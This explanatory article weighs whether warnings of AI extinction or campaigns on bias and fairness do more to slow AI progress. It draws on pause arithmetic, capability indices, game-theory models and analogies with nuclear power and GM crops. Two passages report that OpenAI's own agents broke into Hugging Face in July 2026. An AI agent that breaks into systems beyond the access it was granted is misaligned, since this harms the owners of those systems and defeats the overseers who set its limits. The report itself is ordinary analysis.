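# Does fear of AI doom slow AI progress more than ethics and fairness advocacy does?

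## What is being compared, and what would count as slowing AI?

Two kinds of public campaign have pressured developers of artificial intelligence (AI) over the past decade. One warns that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. The other documents harm that AI systems do to people today, above all discrimination by race or sex. Critics of the first campaign call it alarmism or "doomerism" and accuse it of holding the technology back. In this vein, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to people who warn of an AI apocalypse. A competing claim is that campaigns over bias and fairness have slowed AI more. Both claims depend on what "slow" means, and there is little evidence for either.

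### The two campaigns

Extinction warnings, the public claims that AI could end or permanently subjugate humanity, reached their widest audience in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI. Over 30,000 people signed it. In May a one-sentence statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but did not ask for a pause. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable models. The people who issue these warnings therefore include both researchers who want training to stop and executives whose companies fund it.

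Fairness campaigns use research, journalism and activism to oppose harms that AI is already causing people. Campaigners typically ask for tests for bias and disclosure of how a system reaches its decisions, and sometimes for a ban on a single use, such as face recognition by the police. Fairness campaigns are one kind of ethics campaign, a category that also includes protests over surveillance, military use and labour conditions. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, also lists misinformation, intellectual property, privacy and AI's energy use among the concerns of AI ethics.

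The division is partly a stereotype. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) rejects the caricature in which one camp cares about inequality and thinks AI is overhyped, while the other cares about extinction and believes the hype. The two groups disagree mainly about the chance that AI systems will escape human control, which the people who warn of extinction consider substantial and many ethics campaigners consider negligible for the foreseeable future. On most other questions, such as how soon AI will do most paid work, opinions cut across the two groups. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, thinks replacement by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias, but still wants bias addressed urgently. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from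 ethicists, who fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from their own concerns. Experiments are needed to settle whether it does.

People in either group do not necessarily want slower AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reported that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea. They feared that restraint would hold back careful developers and let reckless ones, or other countries, take the lead, and some did not want to antagonise friends who worked on AI. On the fairness side, a campaigner who wants face recognition to work as well on dark skin as on light skin is asking for a better product. That demand can still delay a launch, while a demand for caution can fail to slow development, so a campaign's aims are a poor guide to its effect on pace.

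### Four things that can slow down

"AI progress" covers at least four processes, and a campaign can slow one without touching the others.

Frontier progress means improvement in the abilities of the most capable AI systems, including those that outsiders cannot use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and found three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A commentary on that work, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), concedes that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace has barely changed, apart from one jump, but the internal models refute that argument.

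Release is the step at which a company makes a finished model or product available to outside users. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved. This limited the release of an ability that already existed.

Adoption, the use of available AI by firms, governments and the public, can move at a different pace from AI development. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. People can adopt existing models faster while development of new ones stalls, and they can also ignore new models.

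The fourth process is the building of data centres, which house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models. The usual measure is the capital spending of the large technology companies, which has to happen years before the computing power is available.

If an exposé of racial bias leads a company to withdraw a hiring tool, adoption of that tool ends, but the company's laboratory still trains its next model on schedule. A voluntary training pause stops progress on frontier models while customers keep buying existing ones. If residents block a data centre, this year's models are unaffected, but the company may lack chips for training two years later unless it builds elsewhere. Revenue from adoption pays for training, so a campaign that kept customers away for long enough would eventually slow frontier development too.

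Grace makes another distinction, which applies across all four. Slowing dangerous AI could mean less progress overall, a shift of people and money from riskier projects to safer ones, or a halt to one category of work until its builders can show that it is safe. A shift may leave the total amount of research unchanged, so someone who measures only total spending or headcount would miss it.

### The present pace

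Whether a delay of some months is large depends on how far AI advances in a month. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is from how different AI models perform on it. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

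Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, and warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. By either estimate, the frontier now advances a little over one point a month.

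A higher score does not mean an equal gain in useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can handle. AI has still improved quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) complete unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

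### Routes from advocacy to pace

A campaign changes the pace of AI only by changing what people do. Grace expects broad condemnation of AI to eventually affect job choices, laboratory policies and national laws. Campaigns can also work through investment and research norms.

Investors can slow AI by withholding money from a company or a type of project. Of the ways to slow AI, this one affects frontier development most directly, because chips and data centres are so expensive. But a warning that AI will be immensely powerful can have the opposite effect if it attracts money.

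Researchers can refuse certain work, leave, or move to another team. At OpenAI, the documented effort on safety and alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) grew by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and partly through transfers of existing researchers. OpenAI says this growth quickened after its response to the July incident in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This is a large change in what researchers do, but it does not show that work on capabilities shrank. The timing also suggests that an accident contributed to the growth at least as much as campaigning did.

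Company policy covers decisions to delay a launch, restrict customers or stop a training run. These decisions can take effect within days, and the same managers can reverse them just as quickly.

Research norms govern what scientists consider acceptable to do or publish. Grace's examples come from other fields. Biologists organised a moratorium on early recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on guidelines. In the 1940s, physicists around Leó Szilárd kept nuclear results out of print so that Germany could not use them. Withholding those results slowed a rival, and a secretive AI laboratory may have the same effect, whatever its motive.

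Laws take longer to introduce and are harder to avoid. Grace cites a US Food and Drug Administration ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most AI laws on discrimination regulate the release and adoption of systems, because discrimination happens when someone uses a system on people. To slow frontier development, a law would have to restrict training, chips or data centres.

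### The counterfactual problem

A campaign slowed AI if progress would have been faster without it. Researchers have to infer that counterfactual because they can observe only what happened. Progress at the frontier sped up in the year or so after the 2023 letters. This does not show that the letters had no effect, since progress might have been even faster without them. It also does not show that they caused the acceleration, which coincided with a new training method.

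Anthropic's record in 2026 poses the same difficulty, though the data are better. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that in September 2026, while METR's staff were still working at the company, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The faster growth doesn't show that such calls have no effect, because most of the period METR measured came before the essay, and no one can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved if Amodei had not spoken out.

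Even the cause of the speed-up is disputed. METR attributes most of it to AI that helps with the research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied to the METR report in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), arguing that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic may simply have had the same improvement later. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start. If the cause of one company's speed-up is still open to dispute after a team with inside access studied it, a confident claim that a campaign slowed a whole industry needs strong support.

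Three kinds of evidence could give that support. The first is a comparison group of firms, cities or countries that resemble the campaign's targets but that the campaign did not reach. If a product arrives late only where activists fought it, the activists are a likely cause. The second is a sudden event, such as a leak or a court ruling, whose timing was unrelated to the state of the technology, so that a change just afterwards probably came from the event. The spring of 2023 is a poor test of this kind because GPT-4 appeared in the same weeks as the first letter. The third and most direct is internal documents that state a reason, especially if their writers did not expect publication. A press release is weaker evidence, since a company with a technical problem has an incentive to say it delayed the product on principle.

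### How far a pause sets back the frontier

Even if good evidence shows that a campaign made a company pause, the length of the pause overstates the loss to the frontier, because competitors carry on. Suppose two developers improve at the same speed, developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and A stops for six months. The table shows each developer's ability in months of progress, with A starting at an arbitrary 12.

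| Months since the pause began | A without a pause | A with a six-month pause | B | Best system, given the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 21 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| 12 | 24 | 18 | 21 | 21 |

For three months the frontier stands still. Then B draws level and takes over, and from that point B reaches each level three months after A would have reached it. A six-month pause has cost the frontier three months, and has cost A its lead. Had A stopped for only two months, it would have resumed while still ahead, and the frontier would have lost two. In general,

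delay to the frontier = the smaller of the pause and the lead.

The rule assumes that A stops improving its models. If A merely withholds a finished model, the frontier does not slow, though outside users may have to wait until B offers an equivalent. The rule also assumes that B neither slows down nor speeds up in response to A's pause, that B does not depend on A's published research, and that A resumes at its old speed, with no ideas or chips saved up in the meantime.

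The weakest assumption is that A and B improve at the same speed. If A improves twice as fast as B, then A catches up in month nine of the example, at a level it would otherwise have reached in month three, and the frontier is six months late from then on. Unequal speeds are a real possibility, since nostalgebraist reads the public scores as showing that Anthropic now improves faster than OpenAI.

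In Epoch AI's table of scores, OpenAI's GPT-5 led other companies' models for a little over three months, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led for less than seven weeks before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it in June 2026. On those figures, a six-month pause by OpenAI alone would have set back the frontier by about three months in the first case and by less than seven weeks in the second. Release dates are only a rough measure of a lead, since a company may hold a stronger model in private. When several developers pause together, the delay depends on their lead over the best developer outside the agreement, so a joint pause or a law can achieve more than one company's restraint.

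A three-month delay would be hard to see in the index because three months of progress is only about 3.5 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, roughly three points either side of its score. Revisions add a smaller error. Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 153.99 in one Epoch table and 153.06 in another, a difference equal to more than three weeks of progress.

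## Why would fear of AI doom slow progress?

A delay of a few months would barely show in capability scores, so people who think that extinction warnings slow AI mostly argue by explaining how fear spread by news coverage could influence investors' decisions, researchers' choice of jobs or a country's laws. Some of them dread a slowdown and others hope for one, but their explanations overlap a good deal.

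### Panic and investment

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) gives an annual Luddite Award to what it considers the worst anti-technology ideas and policies. In December 2015 it asked the public to choose among ten nominees. After a month, "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" came first with 27 percent of the vote.

Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, argued in the announcement that frightening claims about AI from famous people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking alarm the public and policymakers. In his account, this alarm weakens their support for AI research, development and adoption, so governments and companies invest less than they otherwise would and AI advances more slowly.

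He gave no figures for any of these steps, and one of his own remarks is hard to reconcile with them. He said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research as Musk, the most famous alarmist of the year, whose fears had evidently not stopped him from investing. Investment in AI also rose steeply after 2015, though it might have risen faster without the warnings.

The vote is not evidence of a slowdown, because nobody had to show that AI progress had been harmed. Several losing nominees on ITIF's (2015) list had already restricted a technology, while the AI alarmists had only given warnings. Some states had limited automatic licence-plate readers, and Ohio was among the places that had banned red-light cameras. Two of the losing nominees, the licence-plate limits and the campaign to ban "killer robots", concern surveillance and military use, which are typical subjects of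 ethics campaigns.

Atkinson (2018) developed the argument in testimony to the Little Hoover Commission, a California state body that reviews government operations. By then his main concern was fear of job losses, but he treated Musk's talk of "summoning the demon" as part of the same panic. He said such panics follow a cycle. At first, people look favorably on a new technology they know little about. Critics then draw attention to a danger, and journalists, politicians, regulators and pundits all have something to gain by repeating it. The most extreme claims get the most coverage, so the claims escalate. Eventually people use the technology, learn what it can and cannot do, and stop worrying. Atkinson thought the United States was in the phase when fear is still rising. During that phase, he argued, policymakers would at best neglect measures that encourage automation and at worst support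 measures that limit it.

The cycle is weak support for the claim that fear slows AI, because it implies that the fear will pass. The history in the testimony has the same problem. Congress held long hearings on automation in 1955, President Kennedy created an Office of Automation and Manpower in 1961, and President Johnson appointed a national commission in 1964. Then jobs became plentiful and people lost interest. Atkinson said that such scares had never produced support for slowing technology, but that this time many people wanted to regulate or tax it. His reference for this is a 2017 news story. According to its headline, the European Parliament called for a law on robots but rejected a tax on them. If panics do fade, a panic can slow AI for long only if it produces something lasting, such as a law.

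### Panic and regulation

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) are mainly concerned with laws. A "technopanic" is an intense public and political reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI poses real risks and that many critics discuss them soberly, but they object to rhetoric meant to terrify people into halting the technology.

In their account, press coverage is much of the reason that fear of AI doom slows progress. An editor at *The Guardian* reported that articles on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as articles on the best case. Heavy coverage pressures politicians to act, and they act on whichever harm looks most prominent. The resulting rules could "chill or cancel beneficial innovation", especially openly published models.

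As evidence of political interest, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite the number of AI bills in American state legislatures, which grew from over 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024. They also cite a report that the State Department commissioned for $250,000, which recommended outlawing models that use more than a certain amount of computing power. The British government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce soon after he proposed confining work on "God-like AI" to a secure facility.

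None of this establishes that fear of extinction had slowed anything by 2024. The bill count covers AI bills on every subject, and most bills never become law. ChatGPT had also brought AI to millions of people in the meantime, which would have interested legislators even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that most governments had yet to act on the more drastic proposals. Italy did ban ChatGPT for a month in 2023, but its reason was privacy. Two American senators who wrote to Meta about its LLaMA model cited spam, fraud and harassment.

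### People who would welcome a slowdown

Atkinson thought human-level AI was about as likely in the next century as an asteroid destroying the earth. Someone who thinks human-level AI is likely and dangerous can accept his claim that fear of AI doom slows progress and consider the slowdown a benefit.

Grace comes close to this position, though her support for slowing AI is tentative. She argues that people wrongly treat restraint as a radical and unheard-of response to a technology. She guesses that concern over safety or ethics has held back several valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic alteration of human embryos. A researcher in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace doesn't try to measure how much progress each technology lost.

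Grace lists several ways to slow AI. People can choose not to devote their careers or fortunes to advancing it. They can also try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to stop, or put pressure on those who disagree through negotiation, payment or public reproach. Campaigners can demonstrate the danger. Laboratories can agree in advance on precautions for defined situations and publish less of the research that helps rivals, and governments can restrict the supply of chips. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most important laboratory leaders would be enough for "a decent slow-down", but admits that she has little evidence.

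She is also not worried about clumsy regulation. Speeding up a particular technology requires knowing how it works, but ignorant rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear something close to this. Both sides think a frightened government could obstruct AI without understanding it, but they disagree about whether that would be a loss.

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2023) predicts that moral stigma could do more than even strict regulation to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He argues that two centuries of fiction since *Frankenstein* have prepared the public to fear thinking machines. Mass unemployment, disturbing sexual uses of AI or a killing carried out with its help could turn that vague fear into a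 conviction that AI work is evil.

Stigma then spreads to people and companies associated with AI. Researchers, who have good alternatives and no experience of being hated, move to fields such as gaming or cybersecurity. Investors avoid AI companies, as many already avoid tobacco and weapons. If a corporation owns a stigmatized AI lab, its share price falls until it closes or sells the lab. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal services withdraw to protect their reputations. Bans also become easier to pass, as they did for human cloning once the public found it repugnant.

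Miller takes no position in the essay on whether such a backlash would be good. The tobacco and arms companies he uses as comparisons still find investors and staff, which suggests that a backlash would have limited effect. He also observes that researchers in stigmatised fields are unusually thick-skinned, because people who mind hostility stay away. A stigmatised AI industry might therefore be smaller but also less responsive to criticism.

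Most of his triggers are harms from existing kinds of AI, including harm to women and racial minorities. Experts who warn of extinction may start the movement, but most of the outrage that sustains it has other causes. If AI slowed in this way, it would be hard to credit either campaign alone.

### The arms-race objection

In August 2022, Scott Alexander considered on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether people who fear AI should treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He pointed out that the people who feared AI were barely separate from the companies, since two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022).

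His objections to a more hostile approach, as Grace summarised them, were the usual ones: other countries or reckless companies would win the race, and safety researchers would lose friends in the laboratories. He added that those friends' goodwill encourages companies to take safety seriously, and that a worldwide agreement to avoid a race looked very hard to achieve. These objections don't rule out that a campaign can slow its targets, but they cast doubt on whether the frontier as a whole would move more slowly or more safely.

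Grace answers the arms-race objection with a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. But suppose that if either player builds, it destroys everything and each player loses ten units. Then neither has a reason to build. Grace also considers a case in between, with a 50% chance of destruction if either player builds. The table shows the average payoff to one player.

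| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player refrains | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying its rival, which means refraining if the rival refrains. If the rival builds, the player loses less by building too.

The result depends on the chance of destruction, *p*, and on the loss that destruction would bring, *L*. A player who builds alone can expect 10(1 − *p*) − *pL* − 1 units, so refraining is better when

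*p* > 9 / (10 + *L*).

With a loss of ten units, the threshold is 45%. Grace stresses that she made up the numbers and that extinction would be far worse than losing ten times a research budget. If the loss is 100 units, the threshold falls to about 8%, which is within the 5–10% chance of human extinction that she reports as the median answer of machine learning researchers.

If the rival is sure to build, refraining is the better choice only when *p* is above 90%, no matter how large *L* is, because the player faces the danger either way. This assumes that a second builder does not add to the danger. In this game, a warning can stop a developer that expects its rivals to stop too, but it has little effect on one that expects them to continue.

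Coordination therefore matters more than fear alone, and Grace thinks it doesn't require a treaty. As far as she knows, countries have held back from cloning humans without any explicit agreement. She also wrote to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied. She found it much like dealing with Americans. Friendly correspondence between researchers is weak evidence about governments, but it counts against the assumption that warnings can only influence one country.

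Grace built a second model to address the danger of holding back careful companies. In it, one developer's safety work also helps its rival, but half as much. In one version, the careful developer does best by putting all its effort into safety and losing the race, because the winner's system will be halfway to safe. This result depends on the winner using the safety work. Grace also responded to the concern about losing friendships with AI researchers. She said that they do not want to destroy the world either, and that people outside the safety community can do the campaigning.

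Alexander has since argued that safety rules would not make America lose its lead. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases him as saying that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to the cost of training. If the second figure is right, such rules do little to threaten the American lead or to slow AI. Only much more expensive measures could justify the fear of losing the race or the hope of delaying AI.

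### Nuclear power

Alexander and Grace both mention nuclear power as a technology that society held back. It is also better studied than the other usual comparisons. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that the number of nuclear plants was growing rapidly before the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and that growth fell sharply afterward, especially in democracies, which had the most plants. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributed the reduction to longer construction delays in democracies and found a larger slowdown in those with big fossil fuel reserves.

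Chernobyl comes close to a natural experiment, since the Soviet accident had nothing to do with the state of Western reactor engineering. But it affected more than public fear. Makarin and colleagues found that US fossil fuel groups gave more to congressional candidates after Chernobyl, and that their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. Fear may have made those votes possible, but a rival industry paid to bring them about. AI has no single competitor that would gain as much from its failure as coal stood to gain from nuclear power's.

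The size of the effect is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about the Chernobyl research, states that the disaster ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. But American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so projects were already running out before the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the disaster as just one of several reasons for the industry's troubles.

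Cost is the usual alternative explanation, but it is hard to separate from opposition. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares construction costs across American states in the years when a mass movement against nuclear power emerged. In states with more pro-environmental politics, nuclear plants cost more to build, but coal plants did not. Coal is a useful comparison because many leading environmentalists of the period preferred it to nuclear power. If these states had just been expensive places to build, coal plants should have cost more there too. The result is only suggestive, but it implies that local opposition may account for part of what a utility records as cost.

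There is little research on how much fear contributed to the nuclear slowdown, and any percentage would be a guess. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of econometric studies of how accidents affect nuclear policy and capacity. In one of them, Fuhrmann found that economic development had a significant positive effect on reactor construction, so a study that doesn't account for growth could attribute the effects of a weak economy to public fear.

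The public's fear after Chernobyl in 1986 was a response to a disaster that had already happened. Chernobyl is therefore better evidence for how the public might react to a deadly AI accident than for the effect of an open letter warning of future extinction.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are a weaker test of whether fear slows a technology, because people in this debate mostly assert the slowdown without showing it. According to the post on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms effectively stopped the industry. ITIF nominated the Center for Food Safety, an American campaign group, for its fight against modified food. Neither ITIF nor Grace says how large the delay was or how much of it came from fear.

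Calling Europe's policy on genetically modified crops a ban also overstates it. Farmers in Spain have grown insect-resistant modified maize since the 1990s, and European livestock eat imported modified soya. Over the same period, farmers in North and South America adopted modified crops on a large scale. European hostility clearly coincided with low adoption in Europe, but it did not stop seed companies from developing and selling modified crops elsewhere. An AI campaign that succeeded in the same way would keep some products out of some markets while frontier progress continued.

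Even in Europe, factors other than fear could explain the restrictions on genetically modified crops. Restrictions can protect local farmers from imports, and shoppers had little to gain from crops that mainly benefited growers. To isolate the effect of fear, a researcher could compare modified food crops with modified cotton, which people do not eat, in countries where the same regulator decides on both. If the food crops took much longer to approve, and the cotton carried similar environmental risks, worry about eating modified food would be a likely reason.

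### How AI differs

A nuclear plant needs a site, a licence and years of construction before it earns anything, so opponents who delay it also make it more expensive. AI companies can earn money from a model within weeks of finishing it, and they compete with other private developers in several countries. If fear stops only the leading company, it delays the frontier by no more than that company's head start, so a campaign also has to reach most of the companies close behind.

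Fast returns also bring AI into daily use, which makes fear subside if Atkinson is right about the panic cycle. Grace doubts that economic incentives are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Penicillin shows that a valuable technology can be neglected for a decade without any opposition, but it is a less useful guide to AI, whose value investors have already recognised.

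Military interest gives governments a reason to resist a slowdown even when voters want one. Civilian reactors have little use as weapons, but a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues complain that people who propose to put advanced AI under state control never explain how they would persuade China to do the same. Evidence from nuclear power strengthens this complaint, because public fear after Chernobyl seems to have slowed reactor construction mainly in democracies. If fear of AI has the same effect, American developers have more to lose from it than Chinese ones.

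AI is in one respect easier to obstruct than crops, because frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make, while farmers can save and replant many kinds of seed. Both Grace and Miller say that pressure on the hardware supply could work. A government could apply that pressure without persuading every AI company, though it would have to accept the disadvantage to its own armed forces or exempt them.

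## Why might bias and fairness campaigns slow AI more?

Few people have claimed outright that fairness campaigns slow AI more than extinction warnings do. Most critics attack one or the other without ranking them. But several writers since 2020 have made parts of an argument for the claim, and one turned that argument into a plan.

### Who has come close to the comparison

In a 2020 Spectator article, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*, the retired computer science professor Pedro Domingos complained that fairness campaigners intimidate researchers and use algorithms to impose their politics. *AI Alarmism is a Distraction* (Omaar, 2022) described warnings about biased AI as "alarmism". Omaar wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, so critics connected to ITIF have accused both the fairness and doom campaigns of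 alarmism.

An undated essay by an opponent of regulation, *The Enemies of Progress*, comes closest to a direct comparison. It lists energy permits, discrimination law and uncertainty over copyright as legal obstacles that already hold AI back. It also attacks "a dangerous fringe" that wants to slow or stop AI research. The essay therefore treats discrimination law as a present obstacle and the wish to stop research mostly as a future one. But it doesn't estimate how much any of these slows AI, and energy permits and copyright have little to do with either campaign.

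### The argument and its premises

The argument that bias and fairness campaigns slow AI more assumes that AI bias has identifiable victims, discrimination law already covers it, auditors can measure it, many of the campaigners work in the field they criticise, and a biased product immediately embarrasses its maker. If all of this is true, and extinction warnings lack these advantages, a company has more reason to fear an exposé of bias than an open letter about human extinction.

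Identifiable victims help a campaign. Someone arrested because face-recognition software misidentified them can sue, testify and appear on television. But many victims of biased software never find out. The World Economic Forum (2023) notes that outside researchers discovered racial bias in a medical algorithm that had scored around 200 million Americans. Its developers had used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software rated black patients as healthier than they were. No patient could have worked this out from a single score. Researchers usually find such harms after a product is in use, when they can get it repaired or withdrawn but are too late to delay its launch.

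People also dispute how many victims there are. Omaar accepts that algorithms can make unfair decisions but objects to treating a few well-known cases as proof of a widespread problem. The contrast with extinction warnings has weakened since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died, but people who fear a loss of human control can now point to a real victim.

Concerns about bias have a stronger legal basis than fears of extinction, because a rejected job applicant in the United States can sue under established law and someone who fears extinction cannot. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be illegal if it screens out one race or sex at a higher rate, even if nobody intended this, unless the employer can show that the job requires it. *The Enemies of Progress* argues that this law stops AI systems from making accurate statistical observations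 and may lower their general performance. The paper does not test that effect, and the law governs decisions about people, so a chatbot that only discusses statistics does not break it.

American courts have applied the disparate-impact doctrine since 1971, long before campaigns about AI fairness. If an employer avoids a hiring tool because of that doctrine, a fairness campaign deserves credit only if the employer would otherwise have ignored the legal risk. Federal enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, although applicants can still sue.

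### What an audit can settle

Domingos doubted that there was much to audit. The blog post *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) discusses his claim that algorithms are "mathematically incapable of bias". The medical algorithm is a counterexample, since it can calculate correctly and still favour white patients if it predicts the wrong thing.

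Some kinds of bias are easy to measure, but there is no comparable test for the probability of extinction. If a hiring tool accepts 50% of male applicants and 30% of female ones, the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. American regulators have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign since 1978, and New York City makes employers publish such ratios for automated hiring tools. In Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, Nathan Matias of Cornell University describes ten years of progress on the subject. He and other researchers thought this progress was enough to support a joint letter on what scientists agree about.

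Even so, an audit may not end the argument. Suppose a lender's model assesses 100 people from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would default on a loan, and in group B, 20 would. The model rejects 40 of the defaulters in A and 16 in B, so it catches 80% of them in both groups. It also rejects 10 people in A and 4 in B who would have repaid, so in both groups 80% of the people it rejects would have defaulted. The model treats the groups alike by these two measures, but it rejects 20% of the people who would have repaid in group A (10 of 50) and only 5% in group B (4 of 80). When default rates differ, a model that wrongly rejects anyone cannot make all three figures equal across the groups. A company can therefore pass one audit and fail another, so critics can keep objecting while the company publishes whichever figure suits it.

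Because bias can be measured, concerns about it may be more likely to delay a product, but the delay may also be shorter. A company that fails a bias test knows roughly what to change and can launch the product once its score improves. No agreed test would show that a model could never contribute to human extinction, so a government that demanded such proof could hold up the model indefinitely. But the lack of a test also makes the demand easier to dismiss, and few governments would be willing to make it.

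### Insiders and embarrassment

Domingos gives the fullest account of how campaigners could slow research from within. He argues that they prefer prominent targets because an attack on a famous scientist frightens everyone else, especially junior researchers. His examples are Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Both stayed in senior research posts for years afterwards. Their treatment is not evidence that junior researchers dropped projects out of fear, though some may have.

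Fairness campaigners inside companies also have little job security. Companies "keep firing ethicists", according to the World Economic Forum article. By contrast, the heads of three frontier developers signed the 2023 statement warning of extinction. They may not want to slow down, but they could halt a training run, which an ethics researcher usually cannot do. The fairness side therefore has no clear advantage in access to decision-makers.

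The last premise is about speed, and criticism of bias clearly can reach a new product at once. Tel Aviv University's *New paper in Information, Communication & Society* describes a study by Maayan Cohen and Eran Toch of popular posts about bias at the launch of ChatGPT. Academics wrote many of the viral posts, and people with different politics then took up the subject and reframed it. But OpenAI kept ChatGPT online, and its audience grew. Embarrassment probably matters more when customers can easily do without the product, or when the buyer is a public body that answers to voters.

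### A plan to slow AI with other people's worries

The most explicit use of these premises came from someone who feared extinction, writing under the name of the famous agronomist Norman Borlaug on LessWrong, a forum where many users discuss that danger. Their 2022 post, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, argued that safety researchers needed more time and that regulation could provide it. Forecasters then expected AGI in about 13 years. The post also pointed out that burdensome rules had already held back American housing, often against the interests of nearly everyone.

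He proposed asking politicians for a committee on "AI bias and public welfare", which would have to approve the release of almost every state-of-the-art model. A publicity campaign would build support with stories about racist software and lost jobs, including a television interview with the family of a man who turned to fentanyl after losing his job to AI. Universities would require ethics approval for AI papers and add a new condition after every embarrassment. Think tanks would give congressional staff reports on the harm done by hastily released systems.

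Complaints about bias normally threaten one product at a time, but a committee with power over every new model could delay all of them for any reason its members found. The committee would control only release, though, so developers could keep training while they waited for approval.

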